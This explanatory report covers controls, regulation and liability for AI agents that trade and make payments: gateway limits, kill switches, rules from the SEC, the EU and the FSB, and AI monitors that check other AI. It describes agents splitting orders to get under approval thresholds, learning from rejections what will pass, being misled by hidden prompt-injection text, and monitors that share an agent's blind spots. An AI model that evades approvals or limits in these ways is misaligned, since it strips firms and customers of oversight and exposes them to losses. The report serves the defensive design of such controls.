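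The quick checks come before approval so that people don't review orders that would fail anyway. A person's approval shouldn't override a hard limit, or staff will get used to lifting limits when they are busy, as they did at Goldman Sachs in 2013.

The gateway's designers also have to decide what the agent should be told when the gateway rejects an order. A precise reason helps the agent fix an honest mistake, but the agent can also learn from it how small an order must be to pass. The gateway could therefore count rejections and suspend an agent that receives, say, five in an hour.

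### How much could one agent lose?

Suppose a fund gives an agent an account with £1 million in cash and sets four controls:

- The agent may buy only shares in 20 large companies, and only with cash in the account. It may not borrow, trade options or sell shares it doesn't own.
- No order may exceed £50,000.
- A person must approve any order above £10,000.
- If the account loses £20,000 in a day, the gateway blocks further purchases and cancels those still pending.

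The £50,000 cap would stop an order with an accidental extra zero, but used alone it hardly limits the total. The agent can buy £1 million of shares with 20 orders of £50,000. If the approval threshold is added, the agent can still buy the same amount with 100 orders of £10,000, none of which needs approval.

An agent could split an order this way without bad intentions. Trading programs routinely split large orders to get better prices, and trying a smaller order is a natural response to a rejection, as it was for Citigroup's London staff in 2018.

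The daily loss limit works if prices fall slowly while the market is open. Once the shares have fallen 2%, the account is down £20,000 and the gateway blocks further purchases. Staff can then sell and keep the loss close to £20,000. But if the shares open 15% lower, the fund has lost £150,000 before the limit takes effect. The limit also resets each day, so an agent that loses £19,000 a day for ten days loses £190,000 without reaching it.

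The fund can close these gaps by limiting the agent's net spending, which is everything it has paid for shares and fees minus everything it has received from sales. Suppose the fund sets this limit at £200,000 and only a person can raise it. If P is the total paid, R the total received and V the value of the shares the agent still holds, then:

loss = P − R − V

V can't be negative, so the loss can't exceed P − R, which the gateway keeps at or below £200,000. Each small loss from frequent trading also permanently uses up part of the £200,000.

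The table adds the controls one at a time. It assumes that the account would otherwise allow uncovered options and that nobody has approved anything.

| Controls in force | Most the agent can have invested | Loss if its shares open 15% lower | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50,000 cap per order | No fixed amount | Depends on what it traded | Unlimited |
| Plus the list of permitted shares, bought with cash | £1 million | £150,000 | £1 million |
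| Plus approval above £10,000 | £1 million | £150,000 | £1 million |
| Plus the daily loss limit | £1 million | £150,000 | £1 million |
| Plus the £200,000 limit on net spending | £200,000 | £30,000 | £200,000 |

The worst case is very unlikely if the agent's money is spread across 20 large companies, because all its shares would have to become worthless. It would be more likely if the agent put everything into one company, but a separate limit on how much it can invest in each company could prevent that.

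The limit on net spending also takes less staff work than approving every order. If the agent has good reason to invest the full £1 million, someone has to raise the limit four times, by £200,000 each time, whereas approving every £10,000 order would take 100 decisions.

The gateway must count pending orders as if they had gone through. Otherwise an agent could send 50 orders of £10,000 within a second, before any purchase appeared in its total, and end up with £500,000 of shares. If the fund runs ten such agents, they could lose £2 million between them, so the fund also needs a limit for the whole group.

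### What a kill switch has to do

A kill switch should stop an agent even if the agent ignores instructions, so typing "stop trading" into its chat window is not enough. Instead, the firm blocks new orders at the gateway, cancels pending ones and withdraws the agent's credentials.

Firms need separate switches for stopping a single agent and for halting a whole desk. If staff can stop one agent that goes wrong only by halting the desk, they will hesitate to act. The person on duty also needs the authority to use either switch without first asking the head of the desk, whose bonus may depend on the trading.

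Stopping an agent completely can leave a paired trade half finished or customers waiting for their money, so a firm can add an intermediate setting that allows only orders that reduce its risk. An agent that has bought 10,000 shares could then sell up to 10,000, but not buy more. The gateway has to calculate which orders reduce risk, because a faulty agent may get this wrong. For payments, the equivalent might be to keep paying wages and known suppliers and block all other payments.

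Some switches that halt trading should work automatically, because a person may take minutes to notice a fault. Besides a loss limit, useful triggers include an unusual number of orders, a mismatch between the gateway's records and the broker's, and a lost connection. If a trigger goes off by mistake on 1% of trading days, the firm will have two or three needless halts a year. Staff may then want to loosen the trigger, so someone outside the trading desk should make that decision and review it later.

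### What the rules for trading programs already require

Regulators in the United States and the EU required controls like these for automated trading before AI agents existed. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks by the broker.

The rule requires a broker to block orders that would take a customer's total orders over preset credit or capital limits. The broker must also reject orders that look wrong in price or size, or that seem to be duplicates. The size check can cover a short period as well as a single order, which helps catch large orders split into smaller ones. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems.

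The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with narrow exceptions for tasks it assigns to another broker. So neither a customer nor the customer's AI agent can take them over. The broker must review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, which paid a $12 million penalty.

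The EU's rules come from MiFID II, a 2014 law on financial markets, and a detailed regulation that has applied since January 2018. They define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides things like whether, when or at what price to place an order, with little or no human intervention. This would cover an investment firm's LLM agent that places its own orders.

An investment firm in the EU must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. It also needs a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders, and it must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Another control stops a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a designated employee restarts it. That employee is then approving another batch of trades,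 much as someone at the fund approves the agent's next £200,000.

Neither set of rules covers payments or loans, so they would not stop an agent from sending £240,000 to the wrong steel supplier. The US rule is also limited to securities, which leaves out bitcoin.

Even in share trading, these controls mainly protect the broker and the market. The broker checks that the customer can afford an order, but doesn't check that the customer wanted it. In the example above, a broker could let the agent spend the whole £1 million because the money is in the account. An agent that sells on a false news report, or pays slightly too much for every share, can also pass every check.

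The EU rules require a firm to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. They were easier to apply when an update meant new code. The regulation doesn't mention prompts, so a firm has to judge whether rewording one, or receiving a new version of a rented model, is substantial enough to require new tests.

### The FSB's final guidance

The FSB's guidance covers all types of financial institutions, including those that make payments and loans. Its draft of 10 June 2026 proposed that firms limit what agents may do and have humans approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain amounts, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. It also suggested that firms could adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

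The FSB's final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents than the draft. CNA reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The FSB says it made the changes because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks that agents pose.

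Splitting a payment into smaller ones can get around an approval rule based on amount. The manufacturer could also require approval when its agent pays a new account, uses a payment method that can't be reversed, or changes a payment because of something in an email. A gateway can check all of these conditions except the last, which depends on knowing why the agent acted.

The FSB also dropped the comparison with employees. Its final report tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the report's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if the agent gains access to new tools or receives new prompts.

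A firm has to repeat its tests of an agent whenever the agent gets a new tool, because the tool can change what it is able to do overnight. A bank, by contrast, checks a new clerk's background once and can expect her to be much the same person next year. The clerk also wants to keep her job, which gives her a reason to ask before doing something odd. An agent lacks that incentive. Some personnel procedures are still useful for agents, such as naming a supervisor and removing access that an agent no longer needs.

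The guidance is voluntary. The FSB described the draft as a menu, not an international standard, and said smaller firms, and firms with less risky uses, could adopt only the relevant parts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) reports that the final version is also a toolkit that firms can tailor.

### Should regulators make the controls compulsory?

National regulators could turn parts of the FSB's guidance into binding rules. In its response to the draft, GFMA (2026), a trade body for banks and securities firms, welcomed the FSB's efforts towards a consistent approach across countries and noted the potential benefits of generative and agentic AI.

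There are good arguments for leaving the guidance voluntary. A £10,000 approval threshold might suit a small broker but would swamp a large bank with requests. A rule written for this year's agents may suit the next generation poorly, and a requirement for human approval could oblige a firm to keep reviewers who approve everything. Strict rules may also discourage firms from adopting useful systems. According to PYMNTS, the FSB's final report warns that not adopting AI carries risks too, including a weaker ability to detect cyber threats.

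The main counterargument is that firms have a reason to choose loose limits. A broker that lets agents trade options without approval may attract customers from one that blocks such trades, and many brokers' agent interfaces already lack a pre-trade limit outside the model. Losses can also spread to other firms, which have no say in the first firm's limits.

Rule 15c3-5 offers a way to meet both concerns. It requires brokers to have limits and to control them directly, but lets each broker set the amounts. Regulators could likewise require an external limit on total spending for agents that make payments or loans, without fixing its size. This wouldn't guarantee good limits, but a supervisor could at least ask a firm to show the largest loss that its limits allow.

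The FSB's voluntary practices may also become more like requirements. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will influence how supervisors judge firms, and advises institutions to compare their own controls with them.

### Can AI monitor AI?

A fixed limit can't check whether an invoice looks forged or whether an agent's explanation matches its trade. Another AI model can attempt these checks on every transaction. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the June draft as a step towards this kind of monitoring, prompted by the limits of human review at scale.

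Suppose again that an agent makes 10,000 transactions a day, of which 50 are wrong, and that a monitoring model flags 40 of the 50 errors and, by mistake, 2% of the correct transactions. That makes about 240 flagged transactions. At ten minutes each, five people can review them in a working day, whereas spending two minutes on every transaction would take 42 people.

This calculation holds only if the monitor can recognise most of the agent's errors. But if both run on the same model, they may misread the same document in the same way. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from misunderstandings that the monitor shares, and it flags none of them. If it flags 80% of the other 20, it catches only 16 errors and misses 34, while its reports look just as reassuring as before.

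Using another company's model as the monitor may help less than a firm expects, since Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different companies traded alike. Giving the monitor different evidence from the agent is probably more useful. If the agent reads the supplier's email, the monitor could receive only the account number, the amount and past payments to that supplier. Hidden text in the email would then never reach the monitor, so the same prompt injection couldn't mislead both.

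A monitor could occasionally stop a transaction for a reason that no rule covers. For example, it might find a local newspaper article about a supermarket that plans to open opposite a bakery seeking a loan, and refer the application to a credit officer. But someone has to give it access to the newspaper, and it has to recognize that the article matters to the loan. A firm can't count on this, so a monitor doesn't fully replace a person's discretion to refuse.

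The safest arrangement lets the monitor block a transaction or send it to a person, but not raise a hard limit or approve a transaction that a hard limit has stopped. If the monitor fails or an attacker takes control of it, it can delay good payments or miss bad ones, but it can't increase the agent's maximum possible loss. The firm can measure how much the monitor misses by planting harmless errors among the transactions, as it would to test human reviewers. These should include some errors that the agent has actually made, because the monitor is most likely to make those too.

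## Who is answerable when an agent causes a loss?

Even good controls won't prevent every loss, and a person or a company has to pay for the losses that occur. The agent can't pay, because software owns nothing and no court can order it to compensate anyone. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites the law professor Deborah DeMott's view that an AI system lacks the capacity to be an "agent" in the legal sense, meaning someone who acts for another person and owes that person duties. Courts have so far treated AI as a tool of the company that deployed it. For example, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a refund that the airline's rules didn't allow. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate and to blame, but a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay.

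The table gives the likely answers under present law in three common cases.

| Case | Who pays first | Who else may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's own agent makes a bad trade | The bank | The model's supplier, usually up to a low cap in its contract |
| A customer's agent makes a payment she didn't want | The customer, if the payment was within the agent's limits | Her bank, if the payment counts as unauthorised |
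| A customer's agent loses more than her brokerage account holds | The customer | The broker, if she can't pay or if it broke its own duties |

### A bank's agent makes a bad trade

If a bank's agent sells shares too cheaply, the buyer can normally keep them unless the exchange cancels the trade. Nearly every US state has a law that lets two computer programs form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what they did.

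Singapore's highest court reached a similar result in 2020. In 2017, a fault at the crypto exchange Quoine had cut off the price data that trading programs relied on, and a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The court could have set the trades aside if B2C2 had known about the other side's mistake, but a program can't know anything, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed when he wrote the code. It found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake, and by four votes to one it held that Quoine had broken its contract.

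This test worked because B2C2's program followed fixed instructions, including a fallback price that the programmer had chosen. With an LLM agent, there may be no person who thought about the price in advance, so a court would need some other way to decide whether the firm took unfair advantage.

If the agent manages clients' money, the clients may bear the loss instead. When a fund's agent buys a permitted share and the price falls, the fund's investors bear the loss because it is an ordinary investment risk. But if the agent buys a share that the fund's rules prohibit, the manager normally has to compensate them.

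The bank will probably recover little from the model's supplier. Suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A bank that pays £200,000 a year for a model and loses £5 million could then recover at most 4% of its loss, and only if it showed that the supplier had broken the contract.

### A customer's agent makes an unwanted payment

Rules on unauthorised payments protect customers mainly against thieves. The table summarises the rules for consumers' bank accounts and debit cards.

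| Question | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a payment unauthorised? | Someone else started it without actual authority, and the customer got no benefit from it | The customer did not consent to it, or to a series of payments that includes it | As in the EU |
| How much can she lose after the theft of a card? | $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out | €50 | £35 |
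| When can she lose more? | If she reports it late | If she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence | As in the EU |
| How long does she have to report the payment? | 60 days from her statement, to avoid losses on later transfers | 13 months | 13 months |

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The agent is neither the customer nor a thief, and the customer has not specifically approved any single payment, so it is unclear which payments would count as unauthorised. The table covers four things that could go wrong if the £100 is for groceries. No court seems to have decided such a case, so the answers are only the most natural readings of the rules.

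| What happens | UK and EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The agent spends £90 on honey she doesn't want | She pays, because she consented to a series of grocery payments | She pays, because the agent had authority |
| The agent spends £140 | The bank may have to refund her, because £140 was outside what she agreed to | She probably pays, because she gave the agent access |
| A thief copies her card details from the agent and spends £140 | The bank refunds her, unless she was grossly negligent | The bank refunds all or most of it if she reports it in time |
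| Hidden text on a website makes the agent pay a fraudster £90 | Unclear | Unclear |

The honey purchase is the hardest case to fix. The legal test is whether the customer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank, not whether she was happy with the purchase. This made sense when a person chose each item, because consent and wishes rarely differed. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* points out that a payment can now result from software interpreting standing objectives, instead of a person clicking "confirm". A signed mandate, such as the ones AP2 uses, would weaken the customer's position here, because it proves that the payment was within her limits.

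UK and EU law offers one partial remedy. If a shop collects a payment whose exact amount the customer didn't approve in advance, she can ask her bank for a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than she could reasonably have expected. A customer who usually spends £40 a month might use this rule to dispute a £95 bill. The rule covers only the amount, so it wouldn't help if she got £40 of honey instead of vegetables.

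The second row shows a difference between the countries. Under the official commentary on US payment rules, a customer who gives another person access to her account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority she gave, unless she has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples. The US rules define a "person" as a human or an organisation, so software doesn't qualify, although the company that runs it might. If the company doesn't qualify either, a bank could argue that the customer made the payment herself using a tool, which would still leave her liable.

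In the fourth row, the fraudster never had her card details and the agent stayed within its limits. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse consumers whom fraudsters deceive into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. But the rule is meant for consumers who were themselves deceived, and here the fraudster deceived only her agent.

Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* finds no specific UK guidance on liability when an agent orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misreads its instructions. It suggests that contracts may need to define when an agent acts on the consumer's behalf and how the parties share losses.

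Companies have less protection than consumers. In the United States, a bank can usually hold a company to a transfer if the two agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. If the manufacturer's agent held the treasurer's login and release codes and sent £240,000 to the wrong steel supplier, the manufacturer would probably bear the loss under such a rule. British law lets banks and larger companies agree to drop much of the protection consumers have.

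### A customer loses more than her account holds

Suppose a customer has $8,000 with an American broker, and her agent loses $19,900 by selling an uncovered call option, as in the earlier example. The broker takes her $8,000, and she owes it another $11,900.

Brokers' terms typically treat any order placed with a customer's login or access key as her own. They also make her responsible for any shortfall and let the broker sell her holdings without warning to reduce it. Such terms cover an agent's orders without mentioning AI. Some banks have named agents in their terms. Wells Fargo, for example, classed all transactions made by agents as authorised.

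People who let someone else make their decisions still owe any debts that result. After the natural-gas options fund collapsed in 2018, its clients' broker, INTL FCStone, went to arbitration to collect what they owed, even though the fund's managers had chosen the trades.

The customer's best argument is that the broker failed in its own duties. An American broker must look into a customer's finances and experience before letting her trade options. If it approved a student with $8,000 for uncovered calls, she could claim it should have refused. A broker that recommends a trade must also act in the customer's best interest. This duty would probably apply to an agent the broker offers as an adviser, but not to one the customer found elsewhere and connected herself.

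If the customer runs out of money, the broker bears the remaining loss, because it still has to pay the clearing house. So even a broker whose terms make the customer liable for all losses has a reason to block trades that could lose more than the customer's balance.

UK and EU rules already limit what a retail customer can lose on contracts for difference, which are bets on a price that the broker settles in cash. She can't lose more than the money in her account for those trades, and the broker bears any further loss. This protection applies whether she, a friend or an AI agent placed the order, but it does not cover ordinary listed options.

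### What happens to the managers

A firm can pay for a loss without any individual having to answer for it. The UK's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most regulated financial firms, is meant to prevent this. Each senior manager has a written statement of the parts of the business she is responsible for. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, she must take reasonable steps to ensure that those parts are controlled effectively and follow the rules.

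The manager doesn't have to repay customers if an agent breaks the rules in her area, but the regulator can fine or ban her. To do so, it has to show that she failed to take reasonable steps. She would have a good defence if she had insisted on a spending limit enforced outside the model and tests after every update, but a much weaker one if she had never asked what the agent could do.

A case from before AI agents shows how the regime applies to bought technology. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without making sure the bank had properly examined that assurance. Most UK firms rely on vendors' assurances about the important AI systems they buy, so their managers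 could face the same criticism.

It isn't always clear which manager is responsible. An agent that trades might fall under the head of trading, the technology chief who installed it or the risk officer who approved its limits. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that the FCA will expect a firm to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for them. The guidance, published in October, creates no new regulatory expectations. The lawyer David Rundle complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it does little to clarify what regulators expect.

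The regime also doesn't cover companies that provide only payment services or electronic money. Nearly 1,200 firms, including banks' fintech competitors, have permission for these activities, according to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026). The consultation asks whether their senior managers should have more responsibility, mainly to reduce financial crime. Linklaters reports that the FCA has suggested extending a version of the regime to these firms.

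The United States has no direct equivalent, but FINRA's rules require brokers to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to ensure compliance, and to put a qualified person in charge of each type of business. The SEC can punish both the firm and a supervisor who fails to supervise reasonably. FINRA told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

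### Can the model's supplier stay out of it?

A company that only sells a model to a bank usually needs no financial licence, but it may need one if it offers an agent directly to consumers. According to The Paypers, the FCA warned in November 2026 that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorisation. Arranging credit, giving financial advice and providing payment services can all require it. An authorised supplier must follow the FCA's rules, and its customers can usually take complaints to an ombudsman.

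A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the FCA to review the boundary of regulation within three to six months of July, but only Parliament can change that boundary.

The EU has made it easier to sue software companies, but not for most losses of money. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Consumers can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving that the maker was careless, but they cannot claim under the directive for savings that an agent loses by mistake. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

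### Are the existing rules enough?

For years, the UK authorities maintained that existing rules applied to AI. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), a report MPs published in January, criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for a risky "wait and see" approach. The MPs wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection applies to AI and what it expects of senior managers. All three authorities rejected the criticism in April. According to FIN's *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), they stressed that existing frameworks already apply to AI and promised to intervene in proportion to the risk.

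But the FCA's position on payments had begun to change. Payment Expert (2026) noted in March that the regulator was going beyond applying existing frameworks, because the requirement for a customer's explicit consent was written with humans in mind. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported that in April a forum of four UK regulators, including the FCA, warned that agents were making liability and consent less clear.

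On 30 June, Breeden said that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She listed consent to multiple transactions, disputes and liability for wrong payments among the biggest open issues. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called the speech a potential shift in the Bank's approach. Breeden announced no rule and said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed".

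The FCA's Mills Review, published a month later, found that the overall framework "remains sound". The firms that contributed wanted to know how to comply with the Senior Managers regime as their systems become more autonomous, and none wanted to change how it assigns accountability. Firms have an interest in avoiding new duties, but there are good reasons to keep rules that don't depend on the technology. A firm can't escape such a rule by replacing an employee with an agent. A special rule for agents would need a definition of an agent, and vendors already use the label loosely. It could also go out of date quickly, because more than 20 frontier models came out while Mills was working on the review.

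These arguments are convincing for a bank's own agent, because the bank chose it, can limit it and already bears its losses. The arguments are weaker for customers' payments, because even a technology-neutral rule can depend on an idea, such as consent, that assumes a person looked at the payment. In its July consultation, the Treasury concedes that the payment rules predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents, and asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating.

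Deciding who is answerable means deciding who should bear the cost of an unwanted purchase. Suppose one agent payment in 500 is unwanted and costs £40, an average of 8p per payment. The agent's provider could halve the error rate by spending 2p per payment on better checks, which would save 4p. If customers bear the losses, the provider gains nothing directly from those checks. If banks bear them, they may block the agent because they can't improve it. Making the provider pay would give it a reason to add the checks, but customers could then claim that they never wanted a purchase they regret.

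A private scheme could settle some of these disputes without a new law. The Payments Association reports that in April 2026 American Express became the first card network to launch purchase protection for agents' transactions. A network can decide which agents qualify and withdraw the protection from those that make too many mistakes. But American Express's scheme doesn't cover customers who pay by bank transfer or with another card.

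The FCA has since set out its expectations on a web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which it plans to update regularly. The FCA warns technology companies and asks firms to consider the liabilities they could take on by accepting agents' instructions. The Paypers reports that the FCA also plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

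Authorities elsewhere have mostly kept responsibility with the firm without settling the details. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. By July 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally agreed on new payment rules that strengthen refunds for customers who fall for fraudsters posing as their bank, but the rules don't specify who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing and no fraud is involved.

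In April 2026, the US banking agencies updated their guidance on model risk but left out generative and agentic AI, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". They promised to ask for comments on both later. Better Markets objects that this leaves banks to govern the risks themselves just as agents start to make important decisions. Banks still have their ordinary duties and their liabilities to customers, but they have less guidance on what supervisors would consider adequate.

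Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would make a financial institution's board and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risks, including those from AI agents. The Singapore government's voluntary framework from January 2026, which covers all industries, recommends human approval at important points, such as before an agent does something irreversible.
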